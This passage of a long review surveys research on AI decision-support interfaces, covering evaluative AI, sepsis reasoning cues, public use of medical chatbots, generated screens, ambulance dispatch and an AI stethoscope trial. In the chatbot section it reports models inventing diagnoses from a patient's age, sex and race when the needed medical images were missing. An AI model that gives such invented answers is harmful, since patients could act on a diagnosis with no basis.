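ExtendAI saved almost no time compared with the first round, which people completed without AI in 18 minutes on average. When they used ExtendAI, they spent about half of their time writing. Its comments seemed most useful to people who had a rough plan but were still deciding. People who had already worked out a plan tended to defend it, and one admitted to looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy. Feedback may therefore come too late if the system first asks for a complete rationale.

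### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a more general approach called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering. Miller illustrates it with two hypothetical friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you bring up, but never gives you an answer.

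When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they preferred, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. That probably overstates the demand for Prudence, because the investors, who had used a version of each, were almost evenly divided.

The difference matters most when the person disagrees with the AI. If the midwife thinks a woman labelled "high" is at low risk, the clinic screen gives her no way to test that view. An evaluative display would show her the evidence in the record for and against each possibility, and she could choose which possibility to examine.

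Miller bases the proposal partly on Gary Klein's later research, which found that people use intuition to narrow a decision to a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. Good decision makers also look for evidence against the option they favour. Miller therefore warns against designs that try to replace intuition with slow analysis, because experts' intuition contains much of what they know.

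The paper is a position paper, and later experiments gave conflicting results about whether the idea works. Le and colleagues (2024) had people classify house prices as low, medium or high from six features. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that, in this experiment, people who saw evidence about the different options made better decisions than those who got recommendations or only explanations, and took no longer.

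Kornowicz's own experiment, preregistered and run online, had a less favourable result. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. They received £3 plus up to £6 for accuracy. One group had no AI. The others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence. The buttons represented evaluative AI, because they let people decide what to look at and when. The buttons did not significantly improve the estimates, and people engaged only superficially with the evidence.

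The buttons may be part of the reason, since Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default. The kind of evidence may also matter. Kornowicz used Shapley values from the model that produced the recommendations. For each person, these values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so anyone who compares the two lists can roughly infer the recommendation. Participants also had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. Together, these features left Prudence with little advantage over Bluster. Miller had in mind experts with several hypotheses and knowledge of their own, whereas Kornowicz's participants were members of the public guessing strangers' incomes.

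Tests of parts of the idea have been more encouraging, though not all found a benefit. In a study by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), cited by Kornowicz, people who saw an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more. Cresswell and colleagues (2024) improved people's accuracy in an image task by showing them the few most likely answers. But Carton and colleagues (2020) found no benefit from explanations, recommendations or both when the AI performed worse than the people it was meant to help.

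### Eight cues for treating sepsis

Scores like these can't show which part of an expert's thinking a piece of evidence affects. To study this, Sivaraman and colleagues treated an interface as a collection of reasoning cues, each a single piece of AI-derived information that can influence a decision. A recommendation is one kind of cue.

They chose sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Doctors can raise a patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids or with drugs called vasopressors. Later they may give diuretics to remove excess fluid. All three treatments can cause harm, and guidelines leave much to the doctor's judgement, including how much fluid to give.

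The researchers used the records of 30,398 intensive care patients from an American hospital. They trained a model on half of the records by corrupting parts of each one and having the model reconstruct the original. This gave them a numerical representation of each patient's condition, in which similar patients should be close together. For a new patient, the system found the 100 nearest neighbours and derived all eight cues from them.

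| Cue | What the physician saw |
|---|---|
| Consistent features | Up to three features that the patient shared most closely with the 100 |
| Unusual features | Features in which the patient differed most from them |
| Risk score | The share who died in hospital, or who were on vasopressors 12 hours later |
| Difference in risk by plan | Whether patients who had a given treatment fared differently from the others |
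| Common action | How often clinicians had given that treatment |
| Consensus action | Whether more than 60% had received the same treatment |
| Plan mention | The name of a treatment anywhere on the screen |
| Recommended plan | A treatment presented as the best |

The researchers combined these cues in seven interfaces. One described the patient's features. Two gave a risk score, either for death or for needing vasopressors. Two interactive versions let the physician choose a treatment and see the risk among similar patients who had received it. The sixth showed what earlier clinicians had done, and the seventh recommended a treatment.

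Before showing anyone these interfaces, the researchers followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals. Clinicians saw little use for AI in decisions already covered by protocols, such as starting antibiotics when they first suspect sepsis. The clinicians, one of whom called the unit an "evidence-free zone", were more interested in help with decisions that colleagues disagree about, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw a treatment.

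Then 25 physicians in specialist training each worked through four real cases on a screen while thinking aloud. They used a different interface for each of three cases and had no AI for the remaining one. The researchers coded each hypothesis, doubt and plan the physicians mentioned, along with any visible influence of a cue, and identified eleven patterns of influence.

### How the cues changed the physicians' thinking

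Some cues affected which plans physicians considered. Seeing a plan mentioned could make a physician consider it as an alternative, and a surprising figure could prompt a new idea. For example, one physician was puzzled that the system favoured stopping both fluids and vasopressors, then realised that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure. Cues could also make physicians doubt a plan. Another physician chose to stop fluids and give diuretics, saw that "pretty much nobody did that", and began to consider other ways to deal with the excess fluid.

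Other cues changed the physician's picture of the patient. For a woman the researchers called Deborah, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease as unusual. Valve disease was a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed none. The cue prompted four of the five physicians who saw it to look for more evidence to resolve the contradiction, and they decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre.

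A mid-range risk score could also help a physician judge how uncertain she should be. In one case, it led a physician to give a patient a small amount of fluid to see how the patient responded.

When physicians agreed with the system, most often a cue had confirmed what they already thought. Less often, they had no plan and accepted the one on the screen. Sometimes they adapted a recommendation, for instance by delaying a second vasopressor until they had seen the effect of fluids. Rejecting a recommendation could also be useful. When the system favoured giving a patient neither fluids nor vasopressors, one physician disagreed and, while explaining why, arrived at a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease.

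When physicians were already weighing two plans, a difference in predicted risk could determine which one they preferred. If the predicted risks did not differ, some physicians were reassured that either plan was reasonable and chose the one they were used to.

The consistent features, which were the cue most like an ordinary explanation, had no observable influence. The unusual features, by contrast, showed the physicians aspects of the case that might need attention.

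### Richard and the power of a mention

Richard, a man in his 70s, had been in intensive care for 52 hours. He was on several vasopressors and needed increasing amounts of oxygen, possibly because he had too much fluid. Nineteen physicians saw his case with an AI display that mentioned diuretics, and 12 of them considered starting the drugs, compared with one of the six physicians without AI. Nine of the 12 then gave diuretics, including one who said, "I wouldn't necessarily have thought about [diuretics]" unless Richard's breathing got worse.

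A display that recommends nothing can therefore still steer a decision through the options it names. The exact figures are uncertain, because even if the displays had made no difference, at most one of these 13 physicians would have been in the group without AI about 6% of the time. The 19 physicians also saw different displays. Six were explicitly advised to take Richard off his second vasopressor, and at least one saw risk figures that favoured diuretics, so some of the effect may come from this advice or evidence rather than from the options named.

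The case of Esther, a woman in her 80s, shows that steering can also have side effects. Many physicians were choosing between fluids and vasopressors. Those who saw that most clinicians had not given vasopressors to similar patients all gave fluids. But fluids might have left Esther needing a ventilator, and her actual doctors gave neither treatment. They gave diuretics, which remove fluid from the body. The physicians seem to have treated evidence against vasopressors as evidence for fluids, the other option they had in mind, although this doesn't prove that they were wrong.

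It is hard to say which options a display should name. One physician wanted the display to predict their decision and delete the irrelevant choices. This would leave less to read, but it might also have removed diuretics from Richard's screen, since most physicians without AI hadn't considered them.

### What the sepsis study leaves open

Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the cues improved decisions, and nobody can know whether these patients would have fared better. Only five or six physicians saw each interface with a given case. The physicians had no patient to examine and no team to consult, and more experienced doctors might reason differently. Thinking aloud also misses influences that people don't notice or mention. The researchers suggest removing one cue at a time in later experiments to learn which help.

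The cues can also mislead because of how doctors chose treatments in the records. Doctors tend to give vasopressors to the sickest patients, so patients who received them may have died more often even if the drugs helped. Choosing similar patients reduces this bias only as far as the records capture how sick they were. The bias might explain why the system favoured giving Deborah and Heather neither fluids nor vasopressors, a recommendation many physicians rejected.

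In complex cases, physicians preferred statistics about similar patients to broad recommendations, and one physician called the statistics "true data". The counts are easy to understand, but a difference in death rates between treatments can be just as misleading as a recommendation based on it.

### When a plain recommendation is better

Process-oriented support can take a lot of time. In the investment study, ExtendAI took almost nine minutes longer than RecommendAI. If a midwife spent that much extra time on each of 20 women, it would add about three hours to her day. The pilots lost no time because they used the quiet part of the flight to prepare. An emergency department has few quiet periods, and a clinic has them only if someone can look at the record before the appointment.

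*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI also demands more thought and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller intends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Koon's *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) adds that people may be more likely to regret a bad outcome if they followed an opaque model and can't justify the decision. This is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't test it.

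For routine decisions with a well-established answer, a recommendation is usually the better choice. In such cases, the sepsis physicians wanted the AI to confirm that they had followed the guidelines, and had little use for new evidence. A recommendation is also better when the AI is clearly more accurate than the person and she has no relevant information that it lacks. If the interface gives her only evidence, she will probably reach a worse answer.

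Zhang and Reicherts report that, in two of their own studies, people relied on recommendations appropriately when decisions were easy but far too much when decisions were hard. The people who most want an answer may therefore be the least able to check it. Process-oriented support could help them understand the problem, but only if they know enough to use it. Pilots usually know which facts matter, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that less expert users may need more guidance from the AI.

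An interface can also provide both, as the combined display did for the pilots. Like cognitive forcing, this lets people form a view before they see the recommendation, but it also helps them form it. One pilot compared it to good cockpit practice, where a captain who wants an independent opinion lets the first officer speak first.

Asking people to explain their view is harder. Some investors found it tedious to type out a whole strategy, and others struggled to put theirs into words. ExtendAI also accepted only one submission, so a participant who didn't know how to act on its comments about the chosen funds had no way to ask.

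## Deciding through conversation and through screens the AI generates

In a dialogue, that participant could have asked what to do about the comments, but dialogue also gives people extra work. The clinic screen takes its facts from the record, whereas a midwife using a language model in a chat window has to choose which facts to type. The model has to detect what she left out, and either can misread the other without any sign of it.

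### How people establish that they understand each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people handle this problem. Grounding means establishing that the listener has understood something well enough for the purpose at hand. Saying it is not enough, because the listener also has to give some evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a relevant answer or a repetition of what she heard. People want stronger evidence when a mistake would matter more, which is why they repeat phone numbers back but not remarks about the weather.

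Suppose the midwife types, "She had a normal glucose test last time. Should I still order one?" The assistant replies, "If that was at her appointment two weeks ago, another test now would probably add little." The midwife explains that "last time" meant the woman's last pregnancy. The assistant answers that a result from an earlier pregnancy doesn't cover this one, so the test is still worth ordering.

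The first reply misread her, but it was useful because it showed how the assistant had interpreted "last time". A reply of just "No, she doesn't need another one yet" would have seemed to answer her question, and the woman might have gone without the test. Restating the fact that an answer depends on adds a few seconds of reading. The assistant could also have asked which test she meant, if that was worth the interruption under Horvitz's rule.

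Clark and Brennan also argued that people try to keep their joint effort low and that the medium affects how they do it. In a typed chat, both sides can reread the messages, but typing is slower than talking and neither can see when the other looks puzzled. It makes sense to start with a short message and let the other person ask for more. This works with a doctor, who will ask, but fails with a model that answers the short message as if it were complete.

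### What happened when the public consulted chatbots

Bean, Parsons and colleagues tested this kind of conversation in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They then asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating themselves at home. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three language models released in April and May 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). People in the control group used whatever they would normally use, which was mostly Google.

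The table combines figures from The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. In the first three rows, the researchers gave the model the full scenario themselves.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
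| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | No worse than people using a model |

The two columns reflect different problems. The models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on average, some 60 percentage points more often than the people using them did. Better dialogue could have fixed only part of the problem with choosing the right action, because the models alone chose correctly just 56% of the time on average.

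Some users didn't give the model all the information they had. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed or left out. One person mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, although the full scenario pointed to gallstones.

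Not all of this was the users' fault. Two people had the same scenario, a dangerous bleed around the brain. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), one described the "worst headache ever" and the chatbot sent them to hospital, while the other described a "terrible" headache and was told to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints part of the second exchange. The user reported a stiff neck and pain from light, both warning signs, but GPT-4o still suggested a migraine or tension headache. It could have asked how bad the headache was compared with earlier ones.

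More information was lost when the models replied. They suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per case, but people adopted only 1.33 of them, and about a third of those were right. A list of plausible conditions leaves the user to choose between them, which requires medical knowledge. When language models played the patients, they got better results than real people did, so a developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated users will probably overrate it.

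The participants were acting out a script, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms differently. The models also ran without the background instructions of a consumer product, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI says that it has since retired the version the study tested and that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, though that figure doesn't measure whether they ask the right questions. The researchers plan a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time. The study's percentages describe the models of spring 2024 and can't show how well people do with a chatbot today, which would require repeating the experiment with 2026 models.

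### When the model leads the conversation

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical chatbots tend to skip taking the patient's history and start from an already well-formulated question. An assistant could take some of that history itself by asking for the facts it needs.

*SymptomAI* (2026) compared five versions of a symptom checker built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The basic version was told only to keep to health topics, so users volunteered whatever they thought relevant. The versions that asked users for more information were more accurate. Those that used standard questions from clinicians were 77.5% accurate, and those that let the model choose its own questions were 72.1% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. A designer may not need a fixed script, though a script could still be somewhat better.

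People can lose patience with too many questions, especially if they get no answer until the end. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested an assistant that puts a provisional answer in one column and questions about the user's circumstances in another. The assistant asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary chatbot. The 130 Americans who tried both on their own health questions preferred the two-column assistant. This suggests that people will tolerate questions, but it doesn't show that they reached better conclusions.

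*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a much larger study, offered to 5,960 adults in the United States. Clinicians rated conversations with a structured assistant as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than those with a minimally instructed chatbot, and about as safe. Participants also felt better prepared for their appointment. The same caution applies here, because the ratings covered the conversation and not the appointment.

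A trial in China did measure accuracy, and it had a better result than the British study. Okaz's *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي*, a Saudi newspaper report, describes how adults without medical training assessed invented cases of respiratory illness in 2025, using either ordinary web search or LungDiag, a chat tool that adds specialist knowledge to GPT-4o. People using LungDiag diagnosed the illness correctly 81.2% of the time, compared with 54.5% for people using web search. The gap was much smaller when they judged how urgently the patient needed care, at 53.4% against 47.1%. Because the British study also tested GPT-4o, the age of the model can't fully explain its result. The Chinese trial covered only one branch of medicine, however, and it doesn't show which part of LungDiag's design helped.

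Newer models can still give a diagnosis when information they need is missing. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to interpret medical images that were deliberately left out. The National's *Patients warned off using AI chatbots for self-diagnosis as flaws revealed* (2026) reports that the models declined in about 82% of the 11,700 responses and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%, using the patient's age, sex and race. According to the study's author, when a 65-year-old white man asked Claude about a mole, it diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response. Most of the facts that patients leave out would be harder to detect than a missing image, because nothing in the message refers to them.

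### A chatbot and a dashboard in a simulated factory

People can often either ask for a fact or find it on a screen. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a commercial factory dashboard with a chatbot they built on GPT-4o in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*. Both used the same invented machine and production data.

Twenty people took part, 18 of whom had studied computer science. Each did four tasks, two with each interface, so only ten people did each task with each interface. In the first two tasks, people had to look up facts. In the third, they had to choose the cutting machine that would save the most if it switched itself off when idle. In the fourth, they had to choose a sequence of machines for an urgent order. The numbers of correct answers in the table are inferred from the statistics Figliè and colleagues report.

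| Task | Time with the chatbot, compared with the dashboard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up a fact | 41% less | 9 of 10 people right with each |
| 2. Look up a fact | 8% more (could be chance) | 8 of 10 right with the chatbot, 4 of 10 with the dashboard (could be chance) |
| 3. Choose a machine to switch off when idle | 46% less | Higher with the chatbot |
| 4. Choose machines for an urgent order | 30% more (could be chance) | No clear difference |

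The chatbot therefore had a clear advantage in speed on two tasks and in accuracy on one. Participants rated it less demanding on all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only for the first. With so many comparisons and so few participants, one or two of the positive results could be due to chance.

When speed mattered, 15 people said they would choose the chatbot and 3 the dashboard. When they needed to be confident, none would choose the chatbot and 18 would choose the dashboard. The other two said both. Several explained that the dashboard let them see the underlying values, whereas they could check the chatbot only by asking again and seeing whether the answer changed. Asking again is a weak check, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

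Most participants knew how chatbots go wrong, and their decisions had no consequences. The dashboard was also new to them, so unfamiliarity may explain some of their trouble with it. One participant said, "I zoomed into a specific machine, I couldn't go back." One of the researchers holds a senior position at the company that makes the dashboard, and the team built the chatbot, so the researchers had an interest in both tools.

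### Which decisions suit which form

Chat works best when a person already knows what she wants to ask and the answer is short, particularly if getting it from a screen would mean combining several values. An example is "Which women due this month have no glucose result?" Chat also helps people who don't know the jargon, because they can ask what a term means.

A screen is better when she doesn't yet know what to ask. Some of the factory participants said that an overview helped them find the question and the chatbot then helped them answer it. A screen also suits comparisons between many options and work that people repeat every day. Figliè and colleagues cite research by Liu and colleagues (2024) suggesting that conversation suits occasional use, while a graphical interface lets people build skill. They also cite an older experiment by Speier and Morris (2003), in which people were more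 accurate with typed queries on simple tasks and with a visual interface on complex ones. The factory study found no such reversal between simple and complex tasks.

Unlike the midwife or the factory manager, someone with unexplained symptoms has the relevant facts in her own head and body, where no dashboard can display them, and she doesn't know which ones matter. Conversation suits her if the assistant asks the questions. If the questions are always the same, a plain form may work as well, and she can see at a glance what she has left blank.

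Many decisions involve more than one of these needs. Figliè and colleagues recommend pairing a chatbot that retrieves and calculates with a display that people can use to check the result. That seems sensible, though they didn't test the combination.

### Screens that a model generates

Another way to combine them is to have the model generate the screen. If the midwife types, "Compare her glucose results with last time," the model could draw a chart with a line for each pregnancy instead of writing a paragraph.

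The model that generates a screen typically receives the user's request, the conversation so far, a description of the available data, and a list of components it may use, such as tables, charts, sliders and forms. Instructions explain what each component is for and which settings it needs. The model would usually use a line chart for a comparison over time, a table for a choice between a few options, and a question with buttons for a missing fact. It returns a structured description of the screen, and ordinary software checks it, fetches the data and draws the result. Alternatively, the model can write the code for the whole page, which allows almost any layout but is harder to check.

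A generated component can be as small as a multiple-choice question. In *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe a research assistant, Deep Cognition, that asks its clarifying questions this way, so users can click an answer or type a longer one. This reduces the effort of grounding, but it also steers people towards the listed answers, much as the mention of diuretics steered the physicians treating Richard.

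The first evaluations of whole generated pages are favourable. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that people preferred generated interfaces to chat answers in about 70% of cases. Leviathan and colleagues at Google reported in *Generative UI* (2025) that people strongly preferred generated pages to ordinary text answers when they ignored how long the pages took to produce. People liked pages made by human experts even more, though the generated pages were at least comparable in about half of cases. Both evaluations measured what people liked. The factory participants found the chatbot more useful but wouldn't have chosen it when they needed to be confident, so preference is a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

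Consistency may be the biggest loss when the AI generates the screen. If the glucose field is empty on a fixed screen, the midwife knows that there is no result. If the field is missing from a generated screen, she can't tell whether there is no result or the model left the field out. Two colleagues who ask about the same woman in different words may also see different screens, and not realise this when they later discuss her case.

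Checking also gets harder. The factory participants trusted the dashboard because they could see the data, and a generated chart looks just like a dashboard. But if the model wrote the numbers into the chart itself, they are no more reliable than numbers in a chat answer. It is safer for the model to choose the chart and the query while ordinary software retrieves the values. The model can still ask for the wrong test or the wrong dates, so the screen should include a written description of what it shows, just as the assistant spelled out what "last time" meant. The hospital would also have to store each screen if it later wanted to know what the midwife saw.

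The third drawback is that users can't rely on learned habits. People who use a screen daily stop searching it because they know where things are. Findlater and McGrenere (2004) found in an experiment with 27 people that a menu that rearranged itself according to use was slower to use than one that stayed the same. A screen that changes with every request changes much more than that menu did, so users have to search it again each time. This matters less for a question somebody asks once a year.

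For regular work, the best compromise is probably a fixed frame with a generated area inside it. On the midwife's screen, the patient's allergies, test results and risk label would stay where they are, and the model would add a chart or a form below them when the midwife asks for one.

### Seeing and editing what the model works from

Mistakes in a conversation may also keep influencing the replies after the user corrects them, and neither better questions nor better charts will solve this. A language model produces each reply from its context, the text it receives at that point, which usually includes the whole conversation so far. When the midwife corrects a mistake, both the mistake and the correction stay in the context. She can type "ignore what I said about the earlier test", but she can't check whether the mistake still influences the replies.

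*Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting users see and edit the context. Its prototype, Contextify, looks like an ordinary chat with a map beside it. Each message appears on the map as a separate unit that the user can edit, delete or switch off. A switched-off message stays on the map but no longer goes to the model.

Users can also divide a conversation into branches. The midwife might explore in one branch what would follow if the woman had diabetes before the pregnancy, and in another what would follow if she didn't. The branches don't affect each other, so an assumption the midwife rejects won't influence the rest of the conversation. The system can suggest starting a branch, returning to the main line or saving a pattern for reuse, but it does these things only if the user approves. Only the user can change individual messages.

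Editable context gives users a simple way to test advice. The midwife could switch off the message about the sister's diabetes and ask again. If the recommendation changes, it may depend on that fact, but a model's answers also vary by chance, so she might need to try more than once. This is more informative than asking the model for its reasons, because she changes what the model receives and sees whether its recommendation changes.

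This control has limits. Switching off a message doesn't remove its facts from later messages that repeat or build on them. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that after the user has settled the context, a system may look up and add material she can't control. Managing a map also takes effort, and a midwife with one quick question won't bother. Someone who gets many suggestions for reorganising a conversation may start approving them out of habit, as people do with permission prompts. Li and colleagues built Contextify to explore how people would use such controls and what they thought of them, not to measure whether their decisions improved.

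Users may want to change a longer task while it is under way. Ye and colleagues observed in 2025 that commercial AI research assistants typically took 5 to 30 minutes to produce a report, and that users couldn't interrupt them. Deep Cognition, by contrast, shows its searches and reasoning as it works. The user can pause it, question a claim or change its direction, so she can correct a misunderstanding before the report depends on it.

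Ye and colleagues designed Deep Cognition to be transparent and easy to interrupt. In their own evaluation, users rated it about 20% higher than the strongest competitor for transparency and 21% higher for ease of interruption, but only 8.8% higher for whether the results were worth the effort. They also report that it outperformed competing systems by 32 to 50 percentage points on difficult research problems, which is a stronger result if others can reproduce it. As with scheduled checks on an agent, interrupting helps only if the user spots the error.

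## What happens when the interface enters a workplace

People find it harder to spot an error when they are doing several other things, as they usually are at work. The two people who decide when to send Wales's critical care teams each have at least four screens, a tablet, a telephone and a radio, and they talk to each other or to someone outside about every two minutes. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied this work to find out whether and where an AI tool would help before developing one.

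The critical care teams take the skills and equipment of an intensive care unit to patients by helicopter or road. The Welsh Ambulance Service gets nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and gives them all its usual response. In its control centre, a clinician and an allocator on 12-hour shifts look for the 15 or so patients a day who would also benefit from a critical care team. The researcher spent more than 50 hours in this workplace and about 50 more in meetings and discussions, and kept detailed records of 22 hours of the pair's exchanges.

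### Choosing 15 patients from 2,000 calls

Each call first appears as one line on a list, with a location, an approximate age, a code for the type of incident and a few words of free text. Staff use this line to decide whether to open the call and read the call-taker's notes. They then decide whether to seek information from the scene, usually by listening to the live call or contacting an ambulance crew. Finally, the clinician decides whether to send a team. Staff open more than half of the calls but get the fullest information on fewer than 2% of them.

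The list holds about 100 calls at quiet times and up to 250 at busy ones, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. Calls change position as new information comes in, so staff who look away have to find their place again and work out what has changed. They have no fixed standard for opening a call, and they open more when they have time than when they are coordinating teams already in the field.

The codes can mislead them, because a code may depend on what the caller mentions first. If a caller first says that someone fell over, and then that a heavy object landed on them, the call-taker may record a fall from a low height and ask only about the fall, although the crush injury may be worse.

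Much of the information staff use is never recorded. An uncertain clinician who hears a baby crying on a call about a choking child would ask whether that baby is the patient. After a road accident, she may ask how far the cyclist landed from the van or whether the van is dented. She also knows which hospital is short of capacity, which team started the shift with faulty equipment, and what a particular ambulance crew can do, which often differs from what the documents show.

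Two staff members kept this knowledge in their heads or on paper and spent the whole shift updating it by talking to each other. They gave each other general updates about ten times an hour but asked for them only about three times an hour. Local, shared knowledge like this makes situated reasoning hard to model.

### Where the dispatchers could use help

Wilson and colleagues propose displaying a simple score on the existing list to help with the decision to open a call, rather than taking the obvious approach of recommending which patients should get a team.

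| Decision | What the staff have to go on | Main obstacles to AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Open the call? | One line of text | Little information about each call |
| Seek more information? | The call-taker's notes | Staff may also send a team immediately, which makes the decision harder to model, and bad suggestions waste more time |
| Send a team? | Speech, background sounds, sometimes video, and the state of the teams and hospitals | Much of the information isn't in any system, and staff have no time to check the AI's reasons |

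Staff said they could ask a colleague for the reason behind a judgement and get an answer in a few words. They expected an algorithm's reasons to be long-winded and hard to question, and they worried that the system would take over the screen or scroll the page while they were reading. They hadn't used such systems, and a current language model can answer follow-up questions briefly. But it would still lack the facts that people hadn't written down, and someone would have to type those in every time they changed.

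It is also hard to establish which past decisions were right. If a patient dies before the team can treat him, the records show a dispatch with no critical care, as if he hadn't needed the team. If staff wrongly send nobody, the service's records may not show the mistake. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the best available standard is the staff's own judgement of which calls are worth opening, which they could give quickly for a small sample each shift. A model trained on these judgements might speed up scanning of the list, but it is unlikely to find patients whom staff consistently overlook.

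The score could also do harm, because a low one might lead staff to leave a call unopened and never see the details that could show the score was wrong. The case for helping at this stage is based mostly on feasibility and staff preferences, and the experiment to test the score has not yet been run.

Earlier attempts give reasons for caution. The ambulance service once let call-takers flag calls for the critical care staff, but the flags missed many suitable patients and marked many unsuitable ones, so the service removed the flags. Wilson and colleagues also cite Blomberg and colleagues (2021), who tested an algorithm that alerted dispatchers in Copenhagen to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93% of confirmed arrests with the alerts and 91% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

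### The AI stethoscope trial

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports on TRICORDER, a British trial that gave general practices a stethoscope already on the market. The stethoscope records heart sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then return a yes or no for a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and heart valve disease.

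The researchers randomly assigned 96 practices, with about 702,000 patients, to get the device and training. Another 109 practices, with about 851,000 patients, carried on as usual. Clinicians could decide when to use the device. The main outcome was the number of new heart failure diagnoses over 12 months.

| Comparison | Ratio of new diagnoses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure: all patients in practices with the device, against all patients in the others | 0.94 | 0.86 to 1.02 |
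| Heart failure: patients examined with the device, against similar patients in the other practices | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation: the same comparison of examined patients | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Valve disease: the same comparison of examined patients | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

Giving practices the device therefore did not increase heart failure diagnoses. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports no significant increase in atrial fibrillation diagnoses either. But the first news reports, in August 2025, gave the figures for patients examined with the device. The trial had already finished by then, as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), and only the choice of analysis changed between the reports and the paper.

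Low use can explain much of the gap between the two results. The 972 clinicians who used the stethoscope made 12,725 examinations, an average of 13 each in a year. Even if every examination was of a different patient, they covered only 1.8% of the patients in those practices. If these patients had an average risk of heart failure, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would raise the practices' total by 2.4%. The device also screened only for a weakly pumping heart, whereas the main outcome included every kind of heart failure.

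The other explanation is that doctors chose whom to examine. A doctor is more likely to listen to the heart of someone who is short of breath, and that patient is more likely to get a diagnosis whichever stethoscope the doctor uses. The examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease. The researchers compared them with similar patients, but could match them only on what the records contained. They could link only about half of the examined patients to the data they needed.

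A rough calculation suggests that this selection matters. Suppose the examined patients had three times the average risk. If the device really multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, total diagnoses should have risen by about 7%, or perhaps half that if many examinations came late in the year. The randomised comparison makes even a 3% rise unlikely. The device may still have helped the people examined with it, but probably by less than the headline figures suggest.

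In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an article for Imperial College London, where the trial's leaders work, Medcalf attributes the overall result mainly to inconsistent use. That fairly explains why the trial was very unlikely to find a large effect, but it doesn't establish that more use would have produced one.

### Why doctors stopped using it

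After 12 months, 70% of the practices with the stethoscope had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Kelshiker explained that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with the electronic record. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* gives the same figure and says a wider rollout would need to fit the device into doctors' existing routines.

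False alarms may have discouraged doctors too. Blood tests or heart scans showed that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure didn't have it. That rate may be acceptable for a first check, since the other third had a serious condition that a doctor might have missed. But doctors who find that most flags are false may start to dismiss them, as people with alert fatigue do.

Emergency doctors stopped opening an AI tool even though reviewers thought its advice was good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. Over four weeks, the researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers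 detected no harm to patients.

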